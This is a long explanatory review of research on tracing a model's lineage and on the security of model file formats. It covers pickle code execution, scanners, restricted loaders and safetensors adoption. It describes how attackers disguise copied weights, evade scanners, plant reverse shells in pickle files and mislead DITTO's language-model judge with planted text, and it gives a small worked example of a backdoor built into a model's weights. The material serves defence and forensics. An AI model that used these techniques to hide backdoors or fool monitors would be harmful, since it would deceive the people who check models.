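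The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. For the operations measured, producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second.

Although its name stands for proof of training, the method provides little evidence of lineage. A model may predict a passage well because it trained on that passage or because it trained on similar ones. The method could confirm that Birch's model predicts patient notes well, but not that Birch used the notes in record 2 or started from Alder's weights.

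Hardware may be the most practical way to prove how a model was trained. Erfan and colleagues mention several such systems, including AICert, which ties the training configuration and dataset hashes to evidence from the hardware. If the protected machine records everything that enters the training program, Birch can't secretly leave out a dataset. The auditor has to trust the hardware maker, as with remote attestation of a running model, and Birch has to set up the system before training starts.

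### Inferring the parent from the model

An investigator can look for signs of an existing model's parent model in its weights. Each layer of a network contains hidden units, which compute intermediate numbers. Their order is arbitrary, but fine-tuning normally leaves it unchanged. If each unit in a layer closely resembles the unit in the same position in another model, the two models probably began with the same weights.

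*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and measures how closely the matches follow the original order. A layer of four units has 24 possible orders, so the matched units of two unrelated models would fall in the same order by chance once in 24 tries. With ten units, the chance would be one in about 3.6 million, and real layers have thousands of units.

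The test covered all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, including those with a model that had received 750 billion tokens (fragments of text) of further training. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, came from Meta's Llama 2.

A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units, which changes the file but not the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that first works out which units in the two models correspond. It gave results close to zero for every related pair they tried, even after they retrained whole layers from scratch. Its results for 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between zero and one, as they should be. Unlike the first test, it has no mathematically exact error rate. It can also show which parts of a model somebody copied, and it identified the layers of an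 eight-billion-weight Llama model that Meta had used to make a smaller one.

Another disguise is to double the weights going into a hidden unit and halve those coming out, which leaves the output of a suitable network unchanged. Either disguise changes the file's hash, so comparing hashes won't reveal the copy. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a similarity measure that separated related from unrelated models essentially perfectly on undisguised files, and reports that the measure still worked after both shuffling and rescaling.

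Bin Adil and Aamir have combined several published tests in a free tool. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a seven-billion-weight model, instead of the full 15 gigabytes or so, and compares the sample with a database of base models. It made no mistakes in a trial with 13 derived models and 107 unrelated pairs. This is encouraging, but the trial was so small that, by the usual statistical rule, the true rate of false accusations could still be almost 3% and that of misses about 20%. The tool also found no parent for a model whose maker had increased the number of layers from 32 to 48, a case excluded from the scoring.

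The tool works well on ordinary quantised copies. One such copy of Mistral's seven-billion-weight model scored 0.998 for similarity to the original and 0.003 for similarity to an unrelated model of the same shape. But rounding to four bits per weight or fewer changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does. The tool could therefore link Cedar's file to the right base model but be unable to tell whether Birch had fine-tuned that model before Cedar's file was made.

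The tool can also estimate the proportions in a merged model, because most merging methods come close to adding the parents' weights in fixed proportions. For a model called Monarch-7B, the published proportions were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, it needs a list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent of another model off the list, the tool gave a weight of 0.44 to a grandparent, although it did not classify the model as a merge.

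Similarity scores can be hard to interpret in a real dispute. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir give a range of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models, which makes 0.927 look suspicious, though how suspicious depends on whether those unrelated models are a fair comparison. Their tool reports only that weights are statistically consistent with a given parent, which seems to be the most that such evidence can show.

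None of these similarity tests shows which model came first. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to determine this by using a third model from the same family. If each model had only two weights, it could be plotted as a point, with the parent at (0, 0) and two fine-tuned children at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the two children are 90 degrees apart, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. The directions from the first child to the parent and to the other child are 45 degrees apart, so the cosine is 0.71. The model with the lower cosine is probably the parent.

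This rule picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions across 176 language models from 16 families. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from the lineage that developers had declared on Hugging Face, so the figure partly measures agreement with unverified tags. The rule can fail if two children changed in very similar ways, for instance because their developers used much the same data. The method withstood random noise and the removal of some weights. It compares weights position by position, so shuffling the hidden units would presumably defeat it unless somebody undid the shuffle first.

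If the weights are secret, an investigator can compare the models' answers instead. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the fact that a fine-tuned model tends to answer more like its parent than like other models. It found 80–90% of the true relationships, and 90–95% of the parents it named were correct. Li and colleagues ran this test on their own models, with 160 related pairs and 2,400 unrelated ones. Their percentages work out to 146 related pairs found, 14 missed and one unrelated pair wrongly matched. This could help the hospital if its vendor refused to release the classifier, as long as the hospital could query both the classifier and the suspected parent.

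None of the tests based on weights can detect distillation, since the new model starts from its own random weights. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a test that a trusted authority runs using the original developer's test data and initial weights. In a dispute over theft, the accuser would supply that material, so a signed and dated hash of it from before the dispute would make it much more convincing.

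### Which claims can be verified

An outsider can verify a claim about a model's lineage if the files contain enough to repeat the step that produced the model or to compare the result with the parent model. They rarely contain enough to verify claims about training data.

| Claim | Status | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| This record describes these weights | Verifiable | The weights |
| This is a quantised copy of that model | Verifiable | The original weights, any calibration file and the build settings |
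| These two models share an ancestor | Verifiable, with some risk of error | Both sets of weights |
| This merge used these proportions | Verifiable, approximately | All the parents' weights |
| This model is the parent and that one the child | Partly verifiable | A third related model, and no disguise |
| The developer trained on this dataset | Usually only attributable to a signer | Repeated training or evidence from hardware |
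| The developer used no other data | Usually only attributable to a signer | An exact repeat of the whole run, or hardware that recorded every input |
| An unsigned tag names the right parent | Neither, on the tag alone | The weights of both models |
| The model learned from another model's answers | Neither, from the weights | An admission, or logs of the queries |

A claim that is only attributable can still be useful. If Birch has signed record 2 and a comparison of the weights then points to a competitor's model as the parent, the investigator has both evidence of the true parent and a false statement signed with Birch's key. If Birch had left the parent field blank, the comparison would be equally strong evidence, but Birch could say it had never named a different parent.

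## Experiments on model files that run code when opened

An investigator must extract a model's weights from its file before comparing them with those of a suspected parent. If the file is a pickle, this usually means running the instructions inside it, regardless of who wrote them. Several research teams have built tools to make extraction safer and tested them on harmless and malicious models.

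### How pickle rebuilds an object

A pickle file is a short program for a simple machine built into Python. The machine keeps values in a stack, normally adding and removing them at the top. It runs the program's instructions in order, without branches or loops, then returns the value on top of the stack.

PyTorch commonly stores weights in a type of dictionary called OrderedDict. The table shows how the machine rebuilds one with a single entry, "layers", whose value is 2. The table leaves out some bookkeeping instructions.

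| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, with the name OrderedDict | Imports Python's OrderedDict class | the class |
| EMPTY_TUPLE | Adds an empty set of arguments | the class, no arguments |
| REDUCE | Removes both, calls the class with those arguments, adds the result | an empty dictionary |
| BINUNICODE, with the text "layers" | Adds the text | the dictionary, "layers" |
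| BININT1, with the number 2 | Adds the number | the dictionary, "layers", 2 |
| SETITEM | Removes the text and the number and stores them as an entry | the dictionary with its entry |
| STOP | Returns the dictionary | |

The danger comes mainly from GLOBAL and REDUCE. Here they import and call OrderedDict, which only creates an empty dictionary. But the file supplies both the function's name and its arguments, and by default the machine imports any function Python can find. An attacker can therefore choose a function that passes commands to the operating system and include a command as its argument. The machine would run the command with the permissions of whoever opened the file. The remaining instructions could then rebuild a normal model, so the user might notice nothing.

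Pickle lets a file run code when opened so that whoever writes a class can choose the function that rebuilds its objects. According to Kellas and colleagues, security researchers have publicised the risk since 2011.

### Restricted loaders and the PickleBall test

Two defences are common. A scanner examines the instructions and flags suspicious ones before anybody loads the file. A restricted loader runs the instructions but blocks functions that aren't on an approved list. PyTorch's restricted loader, called the weights-only unpickler, has been on by default since version 2.6. Its list is short and suits models made with PyTorch alone, so it rejects many harmless models from other libraries.

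Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to make a separate list for each library. It works in four steps:

1. It starts from the type of model that the library is supposed to load and analyses the library's source code.
2. It finds the types of object that such a model can contain and the functions needed to rebuild them.
3. It writes a list of names that a file may import and a shorter list of functions that a file may call.
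4. It enforces both lists during loading.

In the tests, the import lists had 767 to 1,816 names, while the call lists had 61 to 64. If a file imports something unlisted, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and stops loading the file only if something tries to use that object. A model with leftover training records of an unexpected type can therefore still load.

The test set had 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Two scanners had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two to get past scanners. A benign model passed if it loaded and gave the same answer to a test input as it did under ordinary pickle. PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%) and blocked all the malicious ones. It added an average of 2.6% to the loading time.

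The table compares PickleBall with three other tools on the same files. ModelTracer comes from *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed, of 84 | Benign files flagged or rejected, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scans for suspicious names | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches what happens | 40 | 0 |
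| Weights-only unpickler | Restricts loading with one fixed list | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Restricts loading with a list for each library | 0 | 51 |

These percentages depend heavily on which libraries are in the set. Two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures, mostly because their files refer to the same code under inconsistent names. Without them, PickleBall loaded 182 of 189 models, or 96%.

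The test set was also difficult for the weights-only unpickler, because Kellas and colleagues deliberately chose libraries whose models go beyond the standard types. The unpickler rejected 38% of the benign models. When they checked 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models, just 15% of the repositories had a model that the unpickler would reject. The first figure counts models and the second counts repositories, but a gap this large suggests that the test set was unusually difficult.

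PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious files, but every one of them called functions that a model doesn't need. PickleBall can't stop an attacker who finds a harmful way to combine functions it allows, though Kellas and colleagues don't know of any such attack.

### Scanners and the DITTO test

A scanner that checks only for suspicious function names can't separate harmless files from harmful ones that use the same function, so it has to flag both or neither. Python's `getattr`, for example, looks up part of an object by name. Many YOLO models use it to find the method that runs one of their layers, but an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous.

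*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that considers how the file uses each function. It lets the machine-learning library find the pickle instructions in the usual way, then takes over before they run. It follows the instructions, substituting placeholders for any risky imports and calls, and discards the routine steps. The scanner then uses a language model to judge whether what is left looks like ordinary rebuilding of the saved model or an attack.

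Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. In three runs it missed none of the malicious files and raised an average of seven false alarms, a rate of 0.7%. The other scanners did worse on the files they could read:

- PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, missed nothing but flagged 28.7% of the benign files.
- Fickling flagged 99.5% of the benign files, because its default list allows very few imports, and missed 1.2% of the malicious ones.
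- ModelScan flagged only 4.9% of the benign files but missed 8.4% of the malicious ones, and it couldn't scan about a fifth of the whole set.

In an earlier part of the same study, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign models. The sample included 21 of the benign models because Hugging Face had already labelled them unsafe, and PickleScan flagged all 21. Excluding them, it wrongly flagged 156 of 685, or about 23%, which is still a lot of false alarms to check.

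DITTO's results depend on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, all of them demonstrations that did no real damage. It made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An attacker might write text into a file to mislead the language model into treating the file as safe. This failed in a preliminary test, but one attempt is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do. An examiner who relied on DITTO would need to record which language model it used and check the extracted steps by hand.

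PickleBall and DITTO each test their own tool on a self-assembled set of files. About a third of DITTO's files came from PickleBall's set, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other. Qin and colleagues ran, in isolation, one of the 84 files that PickleBall labeled malicious and concluded that it was harmless. If they are right, PickleBall's perfect score includes blocking a benign model that it should have loaded.

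### Files that scanners misread

Some scanning failures occur because pickle has no official specification, and Python's three programs for reading it can disagree about which files are valid. Two of the programs rebuild objects, while the third, pickletools, only lists a file's instructions. Applegate and Kellas (2026), in *PICKLEFUZZER*, report that every public pickle scanner they know of relies on pickletools. If pickletools stops with an error on a file that the other two accept, a scanner may give no warning even though the file will load and run.

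To look for such cases, Applegate and Kellas wrote a program that generates random valid pickle files and gives each one to all three readers. It records a discrepancy if only some of the readers report an error, or if the two that rebuild objects produce different contents. It found 14 discrepancies, 13 of them within the first six minutes of a week-long run. Four could help an attacker get past a scanner, and Python's developers have since fixed three of those. A researcher who compared the readers by hand for about 60 hours also found 14 discrepancies. Ten were the same, so each search missed four that the other found.

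Packaging causes similar trouble because PyTorch can find pickle instructions inside more kinds of archive than a scanner may check. Qin and colleagues tried three scanners on seven published examples of this problem, and none of the scanners could scan any of them. An examiner should therefore treat a scan that ends in an error as unfinished, and shouldn't assume that a file is clean just because a hub shows no warning.

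### Watching a model as it loads

Another approach is to load the model in a controlled environment and watch what it does to the computer. Programs use system calls to open files, start other programs or connect to a network. Loading a model from disk should need only a few kinds of system calls, so a model that contacts a remote server while loading is suspicious, whatever its format.

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes MOAT, a tool that uses lists of expected actions. Each list covers one library and one phase, such as loading a model or using it to make a prediction. The researchers built the lists by running 600 models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked the entries by hand. Each list needed only 4 to 21 entries. They then tested MOAT on 77,974 other files from Hugging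 Face, 31 demonstrations of attacks, and 334 files from PickleBall's collection. They report no misses and no false alarms, counting a model as malicious only if it tries to compromise the computer.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, which links each system call to the model operation that caused it and compares the results with 195 attack patterns. It also generates suitable inputs, such as a random image, so that it can monitor the model while it makes predictions. On PickleBall's collection, it raised no false alarms but missed malicious files whose code never ran or did nothing harmful during the test. MOAT had no reported misses on nearly the same files, which suggests that the two teams didn't count the same files as malicious.

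Ali and Case then used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models from three hubs and found 41 malicious ones. Other scanners detected between 29% and 93% of these. The comparison favours ModelShield because the 41 exclude any malicious models it missed.

The scan also shows why a low error rate may still be too high for a hub. A tool with DITTO's false-alarm rate of 0.7% would wrongly flag about 1,015 of the same 145,000 models. Even if it caught all 41 malicious models, about 96% of its warnings would be false. ModelTracer's record has a similar explanation. It flagged none of the 252 benign models in the PickleBall test, yet Ali and Case report that 84% of the models it flagged in its original study were harmless. When almost all files are benign, a tool can classify nearly every file correctly and still give mostly false warnings. An investigator with one suspect file from a compromised server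 has more reason to take a warning seriously.

### Code in other formats

Avoiding pickle removes an attacker's easiest route, but attackers can exploit other formats too. Keras rebuilds a model from the JSON description in a native Keras file by looking up the names in that description and creating the objects they refer to, much as the pickle machine does. Developers can also write a Lambda layer, which is a layer defined by a piece of Python code, and Keras saves the compiled code in the model file. Safe mode, a setting that is on by default, is supposed to stop Keras from loading such code.

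*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, from the same research group as MOAT, examined loaders that are presented as secure and can rebuild a whole model. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws that each let a file run an attacker's code. Some bypassed Keras's safe mode. One of these, also described by Digregorio and colleagues, became public in early 2025. It involved the way Keras looks up a model's components. Hugging Face added a detection rule from one scanner, but other scanners on the hub still missed examples weeks later.

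Some standard TensorFlow operations can read files or use the network, so an attacker can build a harmful SavedModel graph without exploiting any flaw in TensorFlow. These operations may run only when someone uses the model to make a prediction, so a test that stops after loading could miss them.

Accounts of ONNX seem to conflict. Some papers class it as open to code injection, while Kellas and colleagues report no observed attacks. They also write that ONNX and SavedModel permit operations that somebody could abuse "in specific settings", and the two statements are compatible. A graph of standard ONNX operators has no instruction for importing a Python function. But there are less direct routes:

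- A custom operator needs program code that the user installs separately, and that code could be malicious.
- The software that reads the file may have a bug that a malformed file can exploit.
- A careless reader could follow the main file's reference to separate weights and open something elsewhere on the disk.

Whether people call ONNX open to attack depends on whether they count these possibilities or only attacks seen in practice. For an investigator, an ONNX file with standard operators is much less worrying than a pickle file, but any custom operators and file locations still need checking.

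Even with safetensors, running a model requires code from outside the file. If the user's software doesn't support the model's design, the developer may supply Python files along with the weights. Hugging Face's transformers library can download and run these files if the user allows it. PyTorch Hub similarly uses a script from the model's GitHub repository to fetch and build the model. A scan of the weights alone would miss a malicious script supplied with them.

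| Format | How code could run | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | The file chooses functions for Python to call | Malicious files found on a public hub |
| Keras | Lambda layers; flaws in the loader | Demonstrations, some with safe mode on |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Operations that use files or the network | Demonstrations; no real attacks known to Kellas and colleagues |
| ONNX | Custom operators; flaws in the reader | No real attacks known to Kellas and colleagues |
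| Safetensors | Only through code supplied separately or a flaw in the reader | The 2023 audit found no critical flaw in the loader |

### Foreign data in HDF5 files

A model file can also hold material that has nothing to do with the model. Walker, Baggili and Wang (2024) tested this in *Decoding HDF5*, using models that TensorFlow 2 had saved in the older HDF5 format. An HDF5 file is organised like a set of folders, called "groups", which hold arrays of data, called "datasets". Both can have labels, called "attributes". At the top level, a trained model's file normally has two groups, one for the weights and one for the optimiser's state, and four attributes with software versions and settings.

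The researchers added a new dataset at the top level of the file, containing the text of a small Python program. TensorFlow loaded the altered file without reporting a problem, and the model behaved as before. TensorFlow ignored the added program, so this method hid data but did not execute code. As with added metadata, a whole-file hash would reveal the change, but a hash of the model's tensors would not.

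To detect the addition, the team wrote a tool that lists everything in the file without loading the model and compares the result with the expected structure. It found the added data in all five files tested, which held models with between 24,000 and 122,000 trainable weights. File size grew almost linearly with the number of weights, so an unusually large file might contain something extra, but the team didn't measure how well a check based on size alone would work.

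The test was very small, with only five files that all had data inserted in the same place. The results also don't include a false-alarm rate, which matters because models with custom parts can legitimately have extra entries. The tool checks only the structure, so it would not detect changes to the weights.

The most useful finding for an investigator is that the added data disappears when TensorFlow loads the model and saves it again. An examiner who converted the file or saved a "clean" copy before looking inside could lose the evidence from the working copy without knowing it had been there.

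Walker and colleagues also worry that an attacker could use inserted data to exploit bugs in the HDF5 library, some of which have allowed code to run. That risk is real, but the 2022 bugs they describe as especially worrying involve converting a malicious GIF image to HDF5, which loading a model doesn't normally do.

### Opening a model file as evidence

If the hospital's investigator loads a suspect classifier on the hospital's own server, the file might delete logs, change other files or alert the attacker. The investigator might then be unable to tell whether the attacker or the examination caused the damage. Even on a separate computer, a harmful file could interfere with the software used to test it and spoil the results. Converting a pickle file first doesn't help, because ordinary converters load it too.

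A cautious examination would go roughly like this:

1. Hash the original, store it where nobody can write to it, and work on a copy.
2. Identify the format from the file's contents, including anything packed in an archive. Collect any Python files that came with the model.
3. Read the file without loading the model. For pickle, this means listing the imports, calls and arguments. For HDF5, it means listing the groups, datasets and attributes.
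4. Run more than one scanner, record their versions, and follow up any errors.
5. If the case requires running the model, use a disposable computer or virtual machine with no connection to real networks, and record its system calls.
6. Save the records, then discard the machine.

An examiner reads a model file's instructions before running the model because reading is less risky and can reveal code that would not run during a test, such as code that waits for a certain date or checks that it is on the hospital's network. Running the model can then show effects that are hard to predict from the instructions. Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison because it loads a file before analysing it, which they considered unsafe on an ordinary computer. The same concern applies to MOAT and ModelShield if an examiner uses them without isolation.

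A harmful instruction in a model file shows what the file would do if somebody loaded it. To show that the instruction ran on the hospital's server, the investigator would need other evidence, such as a log of the program starting or a network connection to an address that also appears in the file.

The published tests also give expert witnesses some error rates to cite under the Daubert guidelines, but these rates describe particular versions of the tools, tested on files that the researchers mostly assembled themselves. By the usual statistical rule for a test with no failures, a scanner that caught all 92 files in a test could still have a miss rate of about 3%, even if those files were a fair sample of real attacks. Testimony that such a scanner "never misses" would therefore overstate the result.

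### Backdoors in data-only files

None of these tools protects the hospital from a model that loads safely and gives bad advice. Kellas and colleagues state that PickleBall is not meant to stop backdoors in the weights, and Digregorio and colleagues also leave attacks on a model's predictions out of scope.

A backdoor needs no code of its own because the attacker can build it into the arithmetic. Suppose a simplified version of the hospital's classifier uses three inputs: the size of a tumour, *s*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and two yes-or-no entries from the patient's record, *a* and *b*, which are almost never both "yes" (1). It calculates:

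```
h     = max(0, a + b - 1)
score = s - 10 × h
```

The classifier recommends surgery if the score is above 0.5. For a patient with *s* = 0.8 and at most one "yes", *h* is 0 and the score is 0.8, so the classifier recommends surgery. If both entries are "yes", *h* is 1 and the score falls to −9.2, so it recommends observation for the same tumour. Someone who knew this could change a patient's treatment by editing two entries in the record.

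The file only needs to store a few ordinary numbers for this, including the −10. A safetensors file would hold them correctly, a scanner would find no suspicious functions, and loading the model would produce no unusual system calls. In a real network, the effect could be spread over millions of weights, and inspecting them would be unlikely to reveal it. The hospital would have to find the combination of inputs that triggers the backdoor, or evidence that somebody tampered with the training.

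## Which formats developers use, and why older ones persist

Any format can carry a backdoor in the weights, but only some also let a file run code when somebody opens it. How often an investigator will meet such a file depends on which formats developers use and for how long. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2.67 million public model repositories there on 28 February 2026. A repository is the folder that holds a model's files. Most repositories attract little attention. Of the roughly 967,000 that were at least six months old and at least 300 megabytes in size, only 66,909 had two or more "likes". Researchers therefore tend to count formats among popular repositories.

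### Counts of popular repositories

Kellas and colleagues, who built PickleBall, measured formats on the hub ten times between January 2023 and March 2025. They included repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, whose number grew from 2,296 to 16,661. In the last measurement, 44.9% of the repositories contained pickle files, and those repositories were downloaded a total of 2.1 billion times a month.

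Many of those repositories also offered a safetensors copy. The share with only pickle files is less certain. Kellas and colleagues put it at 21%, but they also count 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which is 27.3% of 16,661. That count would be 21% only of a larger total, about 21,700. It seems safest to put the share between a fifth and a little over a quarter. The pickle-only models include 29 of the 100 most downloaded and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel.

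Qin and colleagues, who built DITTO, later found pickle much less often, in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. But they looked only at repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, whereas Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of any age.

The drop from 44.9% to 9.3% therefore does not show a trend. Suppose a hub has 100 popular repositories, 45 of which contain pickle, and developers add 100 more over the next year, nine of which contain pickle. The share across the whole hub falls from 45% to only 27%, because the 45 older pickle repositories are still there. To measure a trend, somebody would have to repeat one of the two counts in the same way at a later date.

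Developers probably use pickle less for new models. *CryptoTensors* notes that many leading language models are now released in safetensors by default, and Kellas and colleagues give Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. These counts can't show how large the change is.

The two teams also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues went by the file extension, which they acknowledge is only a proxy for the contents. Qin and colleagues started from extensions too, but counted a file only if Hugging Face's pickle scanner had returned a result for it or their own test confirmed that it needed pickle. Of the 1,266 files without a scan result, 580 did not need pickle.

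*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* made an earlier count, using the bytes inside the files to identify their formats. It covered 22,834 model files in March 2024 and classed 59% of them as using "unsafe" formats, a broad label that includes ONNX, HDF5 and NumPy. The breakdown by format implies that about 8,600 files (38%) were based on pickle, slightly fewer than the 41% in safetensors.

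| Study | Repositories covered | What it counted | Pickle share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study* | 4,023 of the most downloaded, March 2024 | Individual files, by content | About 38% |
| Kellas and colleagues | 16,661 popular ones of any age, March 2025 | Repositories with any pickle file, by extension | 44.9% |
| Qin and colleagues | 10,023 popular ones created from July 2025 to June 2026 | Repositories with any pickle file, by extension and then by scan or test | 9.3% |

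### What a download figure covers

The 2.1 billion figure counts downloads of whole repositories, so it does not show how many pickle files were loaded. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that had both pickle and safetensors files, and a program that prefers safetensors would never open the pickle file. The remaining 400 million or so were from repositories where pickle was the only format.

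A download also doesn't necessarily correspond to a person, because the figures include automated retrievals by other software, as Wu and colleagues point out. They found only a moderate correlation (0.36) between a model's downloads and its likes. In their data, safetensors was slightly more common among the most downloaded tenth of models than among the bottom 80%, but the difference was negligible when they ranked models by likes. It's therefore hard to tell whether people seek out safetensors or their software happens to fetch it.

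Applegate and Kellas report that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. The number of repositories in the survey grew sevenfold over roughly the same period, so pickle's share of all downloads could have fallen even as its downloads quadrupled.

All these counts leave out models that never reach a hub. The hospital's classifier might well be one, since developers often use scikit-learn for that kind of job. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* cites a 2024 survey of Python developers by the software company JetBrains, which put scikit-learn's usage at 67% and PyTorch's at 60%. Developers have traditionally saved scikit-learn models with pickle or a close relative. Pickle may therefore be more common inside companies than on Hugging Face, though nobody seems to have measured this.

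### How often malicious files turn up

Malicious files are rare on the hubs that researchers have searched.

| Study | Searched | Method | Malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study* | 12,973 files | Loaded each file, recorded its actions and checked suspicious ones by hand | 14 | About 1 in 930 |
| *Models Are Codes* (2024) | Over 705,000 models | Traced how data and commands flow through the code | 91 | About 1 in 7,700 |
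| Ali and Case | 145,000 models | Monitored loading and predictions | 41 | About 1 in 3,500 |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies chose their models differently and used different criteria to distinguish attacks from demonstrations. They are also minimums, because each search could find only what its method could detect.

Of the 14 malicious files found in the smallest search, nine carried the same attack. When somebody loaded the model, hidden code checked the operating system, connected to an outside computer, and gave whoever controlled that computer a command line on the victim's machine. The nine files differed only in the address they contacted. The researchers looked up one of them and found that Hugging Face had flagged it for importing `exec`, Python's function for running text as code, but the warning didn't explain what the code would do.

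The other five looked more like experiments. Three opened a web browser and cleaned up afterward, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed a boastful message. The count also doesn't show whether anyone ever loaded the nine harmful files outside a laboratory.

A much larger number comes from Protect AI, a security company whose scanner runs on Hugging Face. Its database listed 16,977 models in January 2026, according to Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) cites an August 2025 report on the company's scans, which covered 4.47 million model versions. A listing means only that a model matched the description of a threat. The list includes Ultralytics' own YOLO11 repository, and harmless YOLO models often use functions that scanners treat as suspicious. Nguyen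 and colleagues call the listed models "vulnerable", which is fairer than "malicious" but may still be too strong for some of them.

### Who converts old models

In *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) examined repositories older than safetensors to find out why pickle files persist. They selected 1,032 of the nearly one million repositories on the hub in August 2024. Each dated from before September 2022, had changed during 2024 and contained at least one saved model. They then checked each repository's history to see when someone had added a safetensors file.

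They found 418 such additions, 95.7% of which came from Hugging Face's conversion tool. The tool loads a PyTorch file, writes a safetensors copy, and offers it to the repository's owner as a pull request, a proposed change they can accept or ignore. Owners of old models thus mostly adopted safetensors when the conversion had already been done for them.

Casey and colleagues' sampling probably exaggerates this. They included only repositories that had changed in 2024, and accepting a pull request counts as a change, so an otherwise neglected repository could qualify by accepting a conversion. The study did not cover newer repositories, whose developers might have used safetensors from the start.

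The tool had sent requests to 35,094 repositories, but most owners never respond. Owners had accepted 13.9% of the requests, and 83.5% were still open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7% for 2023 to 30.6% for 2024. Owners accepted 93% of the requests from Hugging Face's staff.

Casey and colleagues suggest that developers may distrust the format or the tool. Some surely do, but anyone can request a conversion of any public model, so many requests may have gone to owners who no longer maintained their models and never saw the requests. Only 27 requests had at least two comments from people, and there is no evidence of what the owners thought of the tens of thousands of others.

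There was also good reason to be wary of the tool, because the 2023 audit of safetensors had found that the tool loaded pickle files without restrictions. Casey and colleagues note that in February 2024, HiddenLayer's researchers described how an attacker could use this flaw to hijack the conversion service. The busiest day in the study's data came about a month later, with 131 conversions on 27 March. Casey and colleagues guess that Hugging Face had released a repaired version, but they found no firm evidence.

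### When a converted model behaves differently

In the 27 requests with discussion, the main concern was whether the new file worked. Developers reported files that crashed or would not load, missing files, and models that performed worse after conversion. In one case, somebody converted a refined version of a model, but the new file produced the output of the ordinary version.

Shared tensors are one possible cause of such trouble. Many language models use the same tensor to turn fragments of text into numbers at the input and to help turn numbers back into predictions at the output. A PyTorch file can record that two names refer to the same tensor, but a safetensors file can't, so the converter has to store the numbers twice or drop one of the names. If it drops a name, the loading code has to reconnect the two places. Otherwise, the output layer could start with untrained numbers, and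 the model would produce nonsense even though the weights in the file are intact.

In a discussion of this problem, Hugging Face's developers confirmed that the tool checks a converted model's output. It doesn't compare hidden states, the intermediate numbers passed between layers, so it could miss a difference that doesn't affect the test result.

Casey and colleagues worry that saving a model in safetensors may damage the weights. This seems unlikely, because the format stores each number unchanged. A conversion mistake or the wrong source file would explain the same complaints, and the discussions don't contain enough detail to decide between these explanations.

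Older files still matter to an investigator because 394 (98.7%) of the repositories that gained a safetensors file also kept the PyTorch file. The two files may hold different weights, because the conversion went wrong or because somebody later updated only one. If the hospital had downloaded its classifier from such a repository, the investigator would need to find out which file the server loaded. Tensor hashes could show whether the weights match, provided the investigator read the pickle-based PyTorch file safely and allowed for shared tensors.

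Casey and colleagues also examined 418 posts, pull requests and forum threads about safetensors (by coincidence, the same number as the additions above). Two researchers classified them, with a high level of agreement. Many discussions concerned everyday problems, such as how to load or save a safetensors file, or which file a program should prefer when a folder has several. Some developers worried about the security of pickle, and one valued safetensors mainly because it loaded faster.

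Such threads are good evidence that a problem exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is, because people rarely post about conversions that went smoothly. For Stack Overflow and GitHub, Casey and colleagues also took the posts whose wording best matched their search instead of a random sample, so the proportions wouldn't mean much even without this bias.

### Models that need more than tensors

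Some developers can't easily stop using pickle because their files contain objects that a data-only format can't store. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader rejects, which gives a rough idea of how common the problem is. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in the final month of the study.

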